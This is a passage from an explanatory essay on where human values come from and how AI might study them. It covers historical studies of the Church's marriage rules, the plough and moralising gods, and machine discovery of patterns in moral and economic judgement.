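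The evidence for imitation includes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs did not affect their performance. After watching other children receive discs, they did better when they could earn some. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and began to want them too. But the children may have guessed that the discs were useful for something. Rigoli and Lennon raise a similar doubt about whether people who copy a celebrity's haircut like it or only want to be admired. An extrapolation procedure would have to determine which motive was present, just as it would have to determine why Miriam wanted the flu vaccine.

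When conditions change, new experiences teach some people new values, but imitation favours the old ones because most people still hold them. Rigoli and Lennon think this may be why some taboos survive long after the experiences that produced them have stopped. Suppose the forbidden root lost its poison centuries ago. Children mostly copy their parents' aversion, but a few taste the root and come to no harm, so each generation's aversion is 90% as strong as the previous generation's. After seven generations, the aversion would still have 48% of its original strength. If everyone obeyed the taboo, it might not weaken at all.

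Nobody in that village would need to know how the taboo began. Rigoli and Lennon mention a laboratory study in which people passed problem-solving techniques down a chain of "generations". The techniques improved, though people still understood poorly why they worked. The study shows that a useful practice can develop without anyone understanding it, but, as Rigoli and Lennon point out, it doesn't show that anybody acquired a new value.

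They have not yet tested their account on history, and their examples could fit other explanations. For instance, the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans and gave the surviving peasants much more bargaining power with their landlords. Some historians cite the peasants' frequent revolts as evidence that they then came to want freedom. But the peasants may equally have wanted freedom all along, and only then had a chance of getting it.

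### Cousins and strangers

To find out whether an event changed people's values, researchers need to compare people it affected with people it didn't. Schulz and colleagues tried to do this for the Church's marriage rules. Before the Church intervened, most Europeans lived much as other farming peoples did, in clans or dense networks of relatives, and often married cousins. The Church banned cousin marriage and polygamy, opposed arranged marriages and often made newly married couples set up their own homes. It also ended legal adoption, so many families died out for lack of an heir. Schulz and colleagues argue that people who could no longer rely on a clan gradually became more individualistic, less obedient and more trusting of strangers.

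Researchers calculated how long the ancestors of each country's population had lived under the medieval Western Church, allowing for migration after 1500. They then combined 17 measures of psychology and behaviour into one scale. Some measures came from surveys and laboratory experiments, and others from records of behaviour, such as blood donations and the unpaid parking tickets of each country's diplomats in New York. The correlation between time under the Church and the scale was 0.63.

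But countries with a long Catholic history differ from others in many ways, including wealth, climate and government. Schulz and colleagues therefore made narrower comparisons between people who share more of these conditions. The table shows some of their results, converted to the difference associated with an extra 500 years under the Church.

| Who they compared | Associated difference | Unit |
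|---|---|---|
| Countries, on four of the measures | 0.80 to 1.15 | Standard deviations between countries |
| People in different regions of the same European country | 0.05 to 0.09 | Standard deviations between individuals |
| Children of immigrants in the same European country, by their mother's country of origin | 0.08 to 0.15 | Standard deviations between individuals |

The differences between countries look about ten times as large as those between individuals, partly because each is measured against the variation at its own level. Individuals vary much more than national averages do, so the same change in attitudes is a smaller fraction of their variation. Still, how long a person's ancestors lived under the Church predicts, by itself, very little about that person.

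Children of immigrants are especially informative because they grew up under the same laws and in the same economy. If their values still vary with their mothers' origins, families must be passing something on. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that it could be genetic as well as cultural. Emigrants also differ from the people they leave behind, perhaps more in some countries than in others.

They also had to show that the marriage rules mattered and not some other part of Christianity. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, shared some of the rules but never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage. Its links with individualism were much weaker, though this test was less sensitive because fewer countries had been under the Eastern Church. Among immigrants' children whose ancestral countries had spent less than 120 years under the Western Church's marriage rules, those from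 countries with stronger kinship ties were still less individualistic. This suggests that kinship matters even where the Church had little influence.

In Italy, people in provinces where cousin marriage was more common kept more of their wealth in cash, borrowed more from family and friends, and donated less blood. Where the cousin marriage rate was twice as high, people donated about eight fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of about 28. These differences are large, but the causation could run partly the other way. People who already distrusted strangers may have preferred to marry relatives, and the Church may have spread first to places where clans were already weak. Schulz and colleagues controlled for Roman roads, medieval universities, monasteries and population density in the year 500, which makes some of the alternatives less likely. They accept that it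 is hard to be sure of the cause without a decisive natural experiment.

### Ploughs and paid work

Survey answers about women's work vary even more than answers about trust. In Iceland 3.6% of people agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and in Egypt 99.6% did. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's 1970 hypothesis that such differences came from the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after small children, so where people used ploughs, men did most of the fieldwork and women worked at home. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural and still believed in it after they stopped farming.

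Alesina and colleagues used a database of 1,265 ethnic groups for information on traditional farming. They matched each of 7,612 modern languages to one of these groups and used population maps to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. After adjusting for countries' income and several features of their ancestors' societies, they estimated that the share of women in the labour force (about 51% on average across countries) was about 12 percentage points lower if everyone in a country had plough-using ancestors than if nobody did. The share of firms with a woman among their main owners was 15 points lower, and the share of parliamentary seats held by women was 5 points lower.

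The result for parliament depends on which other causes a researcher adjusts for. With no adjustments, countries with a plough tradition had slightly more women in parliament, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Those countries also tend to be richer, and richer countries elect more women. The negative effect became clear only after Alesina and colleagues adjusted for income. But if the plough helped to make those countries rich, this adjustment removes part of the plough's own effect. The researchers acknowledge this kind of problem with many of their adjustments, and report similar results when, of the historical conditions, they adjust only for climate and how well the land suits farming.

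A more basic difficulty is that societies that already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues tried to address this with an *instrument*, something that affects whether people adopt the plough but should have no other connection with their views about women. They used how well the local soil and climate suited different cereals. Ploughs help much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet, though people use all these cereals in similar ways and get similar yields from them.

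Suppose, using invented figures, that having land suited to wheat instead of millet made people 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the plough, and that the share of their female descendants in paid work is 5 points lower. If the land affects women's work only through the plough, the plough must lower that share by 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 points. But wheat-growing regions might also have developed stronger states or more trade, which could have affected women's work independently of the plough and biased the estimate. Alesina and colleagues allowed for rainfall, temperature, soil depth and slope, and got results consistent with their earlier ones. They also found that children of immigrants in Europe and the United States held less equal attitudes about gender if their ancestors had used ploughs.

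If they are right, the plough is a good example of a hidden process. Someone who tells a surveyor that men deserve the scarce jobs is unlikely to mention soil preparation, and further questioning wouldn't bring it up. Researchers found this explanation because somebody had suggested where to look and others had recorded how people farmed. But the plough can't explain why gender roles differ within Western Europe, because nearly all of the region used it.

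### Neighbours who copy each other

Francis Galton objected to such comparisons in the 1880s because societies are not independent cases, and anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If one village invents a custom and nine neighbours copy it, a researcher has ten examples of the custom but only one of its invention.

We can estimate how much evidence this costs. Suppose a researcher studies *n* villages in valleys of *m* villages each, and the supposed cause varies only between valleys. Let *ρ* be the correlation between villages in the same valley in whatever the theory leaves unexplained. The villages are then worth roughly

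*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 villages in ten valleys and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18. If villages in a valley are exact copies, it is 10. A researcher who treated them as 100 would be far too confident.

Copying can also make two traits look causally linked when they are not. If settlers brought both the plough and a low opinion of women's work into a valley, their descendants in every village would have both, even if neither had influenced the other.

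Alesina and colleagues checked their finding that women did less of the farm work in plough societies in a smaller sample of 186 societies. Anthropologists had chosen these to be historically and culturally independent, one from each cluster of related cultures. On a five-point scale of women's share of farm work, the difference was 1.14 points in this sample, compared with 0.88 in the full database, so societies copying one another probably doesn't explain it. They also showed that the pattern in modern outcomes holds within continents and within countries.

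Schulz and colleagues repeated their comparisons between countries using *Conley standard errors*, which allow for similarities between cases that are close together. They measured closeness by geography and by shared genetic and cultural history, and most of their results held. These checks address overconfidence well, but they are less effective at ruling out a false connection, because correcting for closeness can't identify what the settlers brought with them.

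Schulz and colleagues compared 440 European regions, but a single institution, the medieval Western Church, reached all of them, and no statistical correction can change that. Anything else that spread with the Church, such as a style of preaching or a habit of confession, would be found in much the same places.

### Gods that nobody wrote down

Gaps in historical records can also mislead. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021), a 2019 *Nature* paper by Whitehouse and colleagues used records from 414 societies over 10,000 years to study belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. It concluded that such beliefs appear only once societies reach about a million people. This would make the beliefs a consequence of large societies, and would count against the theory that fear of divine punishment helped large societies develop.

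Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 observations of belief in moralizing gods in the original analysis, or 61%, were marked "unknown" in the database. Whitehouse and colleagues had changed all 490 to "absent" before running their tests and did not mention this when describing their method.

Suppose every society has always believed in a punishing god, but small societies have no writing. Their beliefs go unrecorded, so the researcher enters "absent". Once a society grows large enough to need writing, its scribes mention the god and the researcher enters "present". The data would then show belief in punishing gods beginning when societies became large, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Something like this seems to have happened with Hawaii, where moralising gods first appear in the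 data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them.

Beheim and colleagues then moved each first appearance back by a century, the smallest unit in the data. That was enough to reverse the finding, so that the sharp rise in social complexity came after the gods appeared. When they left out the unknown cases altogether, their model estimated that the beliefs had begun about 960 years before anyone recorded them.

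That estimate also deserves caution. The main analysis covered 12 regions, but the database contained a known absence of these beliefs before their first known presence in only one region, and historians dispute that case. With so little evidence of when people lacked these beliefs, the data can hardly establish which came first. Six of the critics disclosed that they also work on another historical database.

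According to Retraction Watch, Beheim and colleagues posted their critique in May 2019, and *Nature* accepted it 21 months later. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 but stood by its conclusion. Their side had already defended it in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply written within days of the critique. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* analyzes an expanded database and reports that correcting the errors does not significantly change the main findings.

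An AI that studied the origins of values would rely on many records of this kind. It would need to model not only what people believed, but also who wrote things down, what they thought worth mentioning and which documents survived. Otherwise it could mistake a change in record-keeping, such as the invention of writing, for a change in morality.

### Learning from nine centuries of text

In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a collection of historical texts, language models and tests. They feared that AI systems trained on present-day values would reinforce present-day moral mistakes, so they wanted systems that could learn how morality changes. They trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for the people of each century.

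The tests take an AI through the centuries in order. One task is to keep up with people's values as they change, and another is to predict values that people don't hold yet. In a third, the AI influences the simulated people while it learns from them, and it has to keep this feedback loop from going wrong. A method that learns a fixed set of values can't do any of these tasks, so Qiu and colleagues supplied two other kinds of method for others to improve on. Lifelong algorithms keep learning from the latest preferences, while extrapolative algorithms project past changes in preferences forward and learn from the projection.

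Neither method has to discover why anyone changed their mind. Suppose support for some reform was 10%, 20% and 35% in three successive periods. The increase grew from 10 points to 15, and if it keeps growing by 5 points each period, support will reach 55%, then 80%, then 110%. A more careful formula would stop at 100% but would still contain nothing about the causes. It might predict well while those causes continued, but it could not anticipate a disruption like the Black Death. These methods therefore extend a trend. Researchers could put a method based on causes through the same tests, and the most revealing test would be a period in which the trend reversed.

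The texts have the same weakness as the records of moralising gods, because most people in the 13th century could not write and left no account of their values. The historical models were also built from modern language models, so they may still contain information about later events. An AI that used them to simulate people could then appear to predict moral change when the simulation already included the outcome. Even a perfect prediction of people's future values wouldn't show that those values are better than their old ones.

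*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu and a partly different group of co-authors, argues that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write, which entrenches the beliefs. They reproduced this in simulations. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found that diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or change what people use it for.

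### Studying a culture while changing it

Geneticists can breed thousands of flies under the same conditions, but historians can't repeat the Middle Ages without the Church. Studying immigrants' children is a partial substitute because it lets researchers separate the influence of a family's past from that of its present surroundings, though it can't show what Europe would have been like if bishops had encouraged cousin marriage.

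Cultural values are also still forming. In Rigoli and Lennon's account, people's values guide their decisions, those decisions change society, and the next generation learns different values from the changed society. Even a perfect method of extrapolating the villagers' values might therefore give a different answer in thirty years than it would today. Someone has to decide which generation of villagers to start from, and discovering how their values arose wouldn't settle that.

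An AI that many people consult would become one of the influences on values that it was trying to study. Suppose 60% of villagers condemn eating a certain root, and without any AI this would fall by 5 points a year. An AI that assumes nothing will change predicts 60% for next year and advises people accordingly. If nobody listens, the figure falls to 55% and the AI is wrong by 5 points. If its advice keeps the figure at 59%, the AI is wrong by only 1 point. It appears more accurate because its advice slowed the change it failed to predict. Lucas worried about patterns that break once a government relies on them, but here people's reliance on the AI makes the existing pattern of opinion last longer.

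Better records of people's opinions wouldn't expose the mistake, because the AI helped form those opinions. Its makers could withhold its advice from some randomly chosen villages and see whether opinions there change differently. Historians of the Church and the plough can't run such an experiment. The AI's makers would have to start early, because villagers talk to their neighbours, and the villages without the AI would soon hear its advice second-hand.

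## Machine discovery of patterns in human judgement

Westermarck and Boserup each began with a hunch about where a value came from, and other researchers tested those hunches decades later. Computers let researchers start instead with millions of judgements and look for patterns that nobody had suspected. Psychologists have tried this with moral judgements, and some of the patterns held up when they tested new people. AI systems can now do much of this work, though so far mainly for simple choices, such as which of two products is better.

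### Learning from a model's mistakes

The Moral Machine is a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Visitors from over 200 countries made about forty million decisions about groups drawn from 20 types of character, such as girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. Nobody could examine every combination of features by hand, because combinations of three features alone give more than 11,000 possible patterns.

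Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed a way to decide which patterns deserve attention. They applied it to the 15,226,477 decisions that set one group of pedestrians against another, in these steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the decisions, without giving it any theory of morality.
2. Fit a simple model that people can read to the same decisions.
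3. Find the dilemmas where the two models disagree most, and work out what those dilemmas have in common.
4. Add that feature to the readable model as a new principle, and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.
5. Test the most interesting principles on new people.

The readable model gives each side of the road a value,

*v* = the sum of *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ over the types of character + the sum of *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ over the principles,

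where *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* on that side and *u*ᵢ is the value of saving one of them. If principle *m* applies to that side, *f*ₘ is 1, and otherwise it is 0, while *λ*ₘ is the strength of the principle. The model assumes that people are noisily rational, so they save a side worth one unit more than the other about 73% of the time. It began with two principles, a penalty for a side if saving it meant swerving and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

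It may seem odd to compare the readable model with a network and not with what people actually decided. But suppose the observed result for a dilemma is *f*(*x*), the true tendency, plus random noise with variance *σ*². If the readable model predicts *g*(*x*), its average squared error is

the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² + *σ*².

With enough dilemmas, the readable model's largest errors will mostly be noise in the data. A network trained on plenty of data smooths out much of that noise, so the places where the two models disagree are more likely to show errors that the readable model could have avoided. These avoidable errors are the "regrets" in the method's name.

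The largest gap between the readable model and the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4% let the humans die. The readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the share was never above 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise, but it is much too extreme for chance, so something probably went wrong with the records. A researcher who trusted the data would have started by looking for a reason why people chose to save the animals.

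The disagreements between the two models were more useful. In many of them, the car had to kill either a human crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally. For one such dilemma, the readable model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, because the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together outweighed the human's greater value. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. So Agrawal and colleagues added a principle to the readable model that people save humans over animals regardless of circumstances. They then continued through four rounds.

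| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and the two principles | 75.6% |
| Adding six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Adding more contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three features | 76.8% |
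| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Upper limit, from always predicting the more popular answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The gain averaged only 1.2 percentage points over 15 million decisions, but on some dilemmas the original model had got the majority's verdict backwards. Some of the gain was not a discovery, because the designers of the Moral Machine had built the six contrasts into the dilemmas without telling visitors. Recovering what the designers already knew is still a useful check that the method works.

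### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

Later rounds produced less obvious patterns. Agrawal and colleagues published their predictions about three of them in advance and then tested 2,086 new people.

The first pattern is that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. The principle of saving humans over animals made the model worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals, so the researchers had to exempt criminals from the principle. In the new experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than they saved other humans, including a homeless man. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation. They argue that a simple wish to punish can't be the whole explanation, because the model already gave criminals a low value.

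Another pattern involves children who break the law. Suppose someone must choose whether to save a girl or an old woman, and we add an adult woman to each side. In the readable model the two additions cancel out, and people's choices mostly fit this. But when the girl's side was crossing illegally, the additions made people less willing to save that side. Perhaps people excuse a child who doesn't know better but expect an adult to stop her.

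Agrawal and colleagues predicted that the extra adult would matter in four comparisons and not in eight others, and they were wrong about one comparison in each group. They had designed the tests to have a 95% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the 12 comparisons were independent, even a correct theory would get two or more wrong about 12% of the time, so these two misses are only weak evidence against the theory.

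In the third pattern, people gave some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, whom people generally preferred to save, they treated that pedestrian as halfway between a legal and an illegal one. If it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that pedestrian almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this pattern were correct. Few people would be likely to mention such a rule if asked to explain their choices.

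A person still had to read the disagreements and name each principle. The researchers considered this a strength because a human reader may notice when a pattern is an artefact, but they also hoped later work would automate this step.

### Letting the theory vary

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) automated more of the search for theories, this time of how people choose between gambles. They used 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier collection. They searched whole families of theories instead of testing one formula at a time. In expected utility theory, for example, the value of a gamble is the sum of *u*(*x*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of winning *x*ᵢ. They kept this structure and let a neural network find the best function *u*. They then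 relaxed the structure in stages to see which restrictions made predictions worse.

| What the theory allows | How often it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| People value payoffs subjectively | 81.41% |
| They also weigh probabilities subjectively | 82.33% |
| Anything, including one gamble affecting how people see the other | 84.81% |
| A mixture of classic theories, chosen according to both gambles | 84.15% |

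The models improved most when they allowed each gamble to affect how people see the other. The unconstrained network was hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues built the mixture model to be easier to interpret while keeping most of the network's accuracy. The core findings also held for 1,000 problems with new participants.

When data were as scarce as they had been for earlier researchers, human-invented theories usually predicted better than the networks, but the networks overtook them as the data grew. Psychologists may therefore have preferred simple theories partly because they had too few observations to support complicated ones. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a network outperformed the leading theories on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games.

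### One predictor for many experiments

Most psychology experiments produce far too little data to train a neural network. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to get around this by building one model, Centaur, to predict choices across experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments in plain language, including 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained Meta's language model Llama to predict those choices.

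Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. (These are geometric averages, converted from logarithmic scores.) Centaur also predicted choices well in unfamiliar experiments, including one where a story about spaceships became one about magic carpets and another where a gambling task gained a third option. It predicted people's responses better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, and it did well on a study of moral decisions that was also absent from the training.

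Predicting behaviour on a new task is closer to extrapolation than predicting more behaviour on the same tasks, but these tests don't cover people whose knowledge or society has changed. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection draws heavily on Western, educated and wealthy populations.

Several groups have objected to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues that the model has not faced severe tests, lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and would explain little even if it behaved like a person. The news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, on the website Kritik Bakis, reports that Bowers's group found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven.

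Centaur may rely on a shortcut. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that on four tasks Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did after the researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". On two of those tasks, it did so even when given only the choices.

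The order to answer "J" is a less damaging test than it seems, because Centaur's input also showed a participant repeatedly ignoring the order, and a good predictor would predict more of the same. But Centaur also predicted choices successfully without any instructions, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn why people chose as they did. An AI could predict most of a villager's scoldings from her earlier ones without any information about the root.

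Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but they say Centaur could fit such data. Binz and colleagues found, however, that Centaur predicted 64% of people's responses in economic games and only 35% of an artificial agent's. That suggests the finished model is tuned to humans, but the same training method might have produced an equally good model of the agent.

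Binz and colleagues anticipated hostility from specialists, and they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. Their best answer to the complaint about explanation is a demonstration of regret minimisation with Centaur as the predictor. In the task, people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Where Centaur predicted better than this rule, people had often chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two strategies then fitted as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 and the original rule's 181.7 (lower is better).

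This is a good use for a predictor that nobody understands, because people can read and test the final rule without trusting Centaur. The shortcut could still mislead researchers while they look for that rule. If Centaur predicted a choice correctly because the participant tends to repeat her choices, they might look for the reason in the products.

### Machines that run the experiments

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, gave most of the remaining steps to language models. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two rival theories, each written as a short program that predicts choices. It designs an experiment for which they predict different choices, recruits people online, compares the participants' choices with both predictions, writes a replacement for the weaker theory, and repeats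 the process.

The language models were trained on a lot of psychology, so AutoCog might have reproduced the right answers from the training data. To check this, Jagadish and colleagues tested it on simulated people who followed strange strategies, such as alternating between the options or going against the majority of ratings. It recovered several of these strategies in five cycles, though the strangest took 20.

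AutoCog ran ten experiments in which 250 human participants compared products using expert ratings. According to the formula it produced, people weight each expert's rating by the expert's reliability raised to a power *k*, which varies from person to person. If one expert is right 90% of the time and another 60%, the first counts 1.5 times as much when *k* is 1 and equally when *k* is 0. When *k* is 10, the first counts about 58 times as much, so the person in effect follows the best expert. The formula therefore covers three strategies that psychologists had treated as rivals. Two other teams had reached similar formulas by different methods.

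In another run, the experts gave scores instead of simple approval, and AutoCog proposed that people give each extra point less weight as a score rises. Suppose two equally reliable experts give one product 1 and 4, and another 0 and 5. Both products total 5, but if people add the square roots of the scores, the first gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gets about 2.24.

Jagadish and colleagues published predictions from this theory and tested new participants. Participants' choices fit it better than each of three older theories, and they preferred an advantage among low scores 58.2% of the time. The researchers also predicted that raising all the scores equally would weaken a preference. That preference fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 6.1 points. The researchers call the pattern new, but note that it resembles the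 diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory, an established account of choices between gambles.

People still chose the task, the range of possible experiments, the starting theories and the information a theory could use. AutoCog's theories could use the ratings and a participant's earlier choices, but not her upbringing, so AutoCog could not have discovered that upbringing mattered. Automated searches can also produce programs that predict well but make little psychological sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) added a filter for invalid models and a step that deletes redundant parameters. Without such structural checks, the models tended to violate known constraints on behaviour.

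AI agents have done less well when nobody narrows the question for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but could not make substantial progress on the questions. Two papers about AI are limited evidence, and newer agents may do better, but finding the origin of a value seems more like answering these open questions than comparing product ratings.

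### Checking a claimed discovery

Predicting better than a rival account is not enough to establish a discovery. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by Bowers and others that this advantage does not meet even the weakest standard of evidence, because many comparisons would have come out the same way even if the claim were false. A correct prediction that contradicts rival accounts is much better evidence. For example, when Agrawal and colleagues added the same adult to both sides of the road, any theory that simply adds up the characters' values had to predict no change.

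Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If people deny some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt because they assume those pedestrians are breaking the law, telling participants that every pedestrian has a right to cross should remove the difference in treatment. If the difference remains, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it predicted earlier choices well.

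Testing a pattern on new participants helps rule out chance, but they may share the culture of the original participants. Agrawal and colleagues recruited all their new participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The original decisions came from all over the world, but the model pooled them, so it can't show whether people exclude criminals everywhere or only in some countries. To show that the pattern is part of human nature, researchers would need to test it separately in very different societies.

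What people say while choosing can expose mistakes in a model of their judgement that data on more choices would not. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, gave an automated search for cognitive models the transcripts of people thinking aloud as they made risky choices. For 69.4% of participants, the search found a model of a different structural class from the one it had found from choices alone. The models also predicted new choices better, which is a reason to take the transcripts seriously even though people often misreport the causes of their choices.

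Thomas Griffiths co-authored the papers on the Moral Machine, gambles, two-player games, Centaur and AutoCog. That doesn't count against any of them, but confirmation by researchers with other methods and assumptions would add more support than another success by Griffiths and his collaborators.

### From patterns to causes

None of these systems has traced a pattern in judgement back to its historical or developmental cause. People may exclude criminals because of religious teaching, crime reporting or an evolved tendency to shun cheats, and the 15 million decisions are compatible with each explanation. Choosing between them would require different kinds of data. Binz and colleagues hope to add participants' ages and backgrounds to their collection, along with experiments from developmental psychology. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur's makers claim nothing about how human abilities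 develop or evolve.

A system like AutoCog could in principle consider theories about upbringing, but it works by testing an idea and quickly trying another when the first fails, and following a child to adulthood takes eighteen years. For most questions about where values come from, it would have to search for existing comparisons, such as immigrants' children or siblings who grew up apart, and it could not create more when the evidence ran out.

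Researchers would also struggle to tell whether such a system had discovered a cause or retrieved it from its training data. Current language models' training data probably includes discussions of Westermarck and the plough, and even ProgressGym's historical models may contain information about later events. Researchers could avoid this problem by simulating societies with invented histories, giving the system only the later records, and testing whether it finds the event that produced a taboo. Success would show that the system can search for causes, although a simulated society contains only the kinds of cause its designers thought to include.

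## What learning a value's origin does to the value

Suppose a system passed tests like these and then established that the village's taboo on the root grew out of a quarrel with the people over the hill. It would still have to decide how that origin should affect its treatment of the taboo. It could count the rivalry as something the villagers care about and let it influence predictions of what they would want. It could correct for the rivalry by working out what they would want without it. Or it could ignore the quarrel because the villagers now have other reasons for avoiding the root.

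In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compares a distorting influence to a typing error. If a stray "q" appears while an AI is typing "friendly", the AI corrects it unless it finds some reason to prefer "frqendly". He calls whatever produced the "q" an *extraneous cause*. The AI recognises the error easily because it knows which word it meant to type. Nobody has a record of the values the villagers were meant to have, so the AI needs another standard. An obvious candidate is the villagers' own standards, where the AI found its reason to discount Fred's hatred.

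| What sustains the taboo | What the villagers believe on reflection | What the procedure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of poison, and the root is poisonous | People should avoid poison | Count the fear |
| Fear of poison, but the root is harmless | People should avoid poison | Keep the fear and correct the factual mistake |
| Resentment of the rivals | Spite is a bad reason to forbid anything | Correct for the resentment |
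| Resentment of the rivals | A village should defy its enemies | Count the resentment |
| Fondness for an old custom that began in a quarrel | Harmless customs are worth keeping | Ignore the quarrel |

Resentment appears twice because villages with different standards should treat it in opposite ways after the same discovery. Brandt would not consult these standards, since he asked only whether an aversion would survive his therapy. The standards also have causes, and some philosophers think that knowing those causes would discredit the standards along with everything else we value.

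### What an origin is evidence for

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they treat the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, after he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemical knowledge, but benzene is a ring, and chemists believe this because of experiments that did not depend on the dream.

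Learning where a belief came from can still give someone a reason to give it up. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But the pill would have convinced you even if the belief were false, so you no longer have grounds for it. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a value or moral belief loses its support in the same way once we know its origin.

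Suppose a villager starts out 50% confident that eating a certain root is wrong. She notices that it feels wrong, and thinks this feeling is four times as likely if eating it really is wrong, so her confidence rises to 80%. Then she learns that an old quarrel would have given her the feeling whether or not eating it is wrong. The feeling is no longer evidence, so her confidence falls back to 50%. If she concluded that eating the root must be fine, she would be committing the genetic fallacy. If she also had separate evidence that was three times as likely if eating it is wrong, such as neighbours falling ill, she should still be 75% confident.

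A value's origin also doesn't give it authority. A comment on LessWrong, *grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, says that human values are not a mysterious philosophical problem because they have a well-understood source, but knowing the source of a value doesn't tell us whether to act on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved mechanisms inside living things give their values "normative force". This is plausible if it means that such values have a strong hold on us, but if it means that we ought to follow them, it would apply equally to an evolved hostility to strangers.

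Reproductive success is not a human aim just because natural selection favoured it. A father who feeds his daughter wants her to be well, and he may never think about his genes. People adopt children and use contraception without misunderstanding what they want. Yudkowsky insists on this difference between evolutionary and cognitive motives, and suggests that people could evolve sincerely altruistic principles because they also evolved a talent for rationalising their way around them. Someone who learned to stop rationalising would then act on the principles, even if this did not give them more descendants. An AI that tried to maximise people's descendants would be pursuing the evolutionary reason for their values instead of what they value.

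### Street's dilemma

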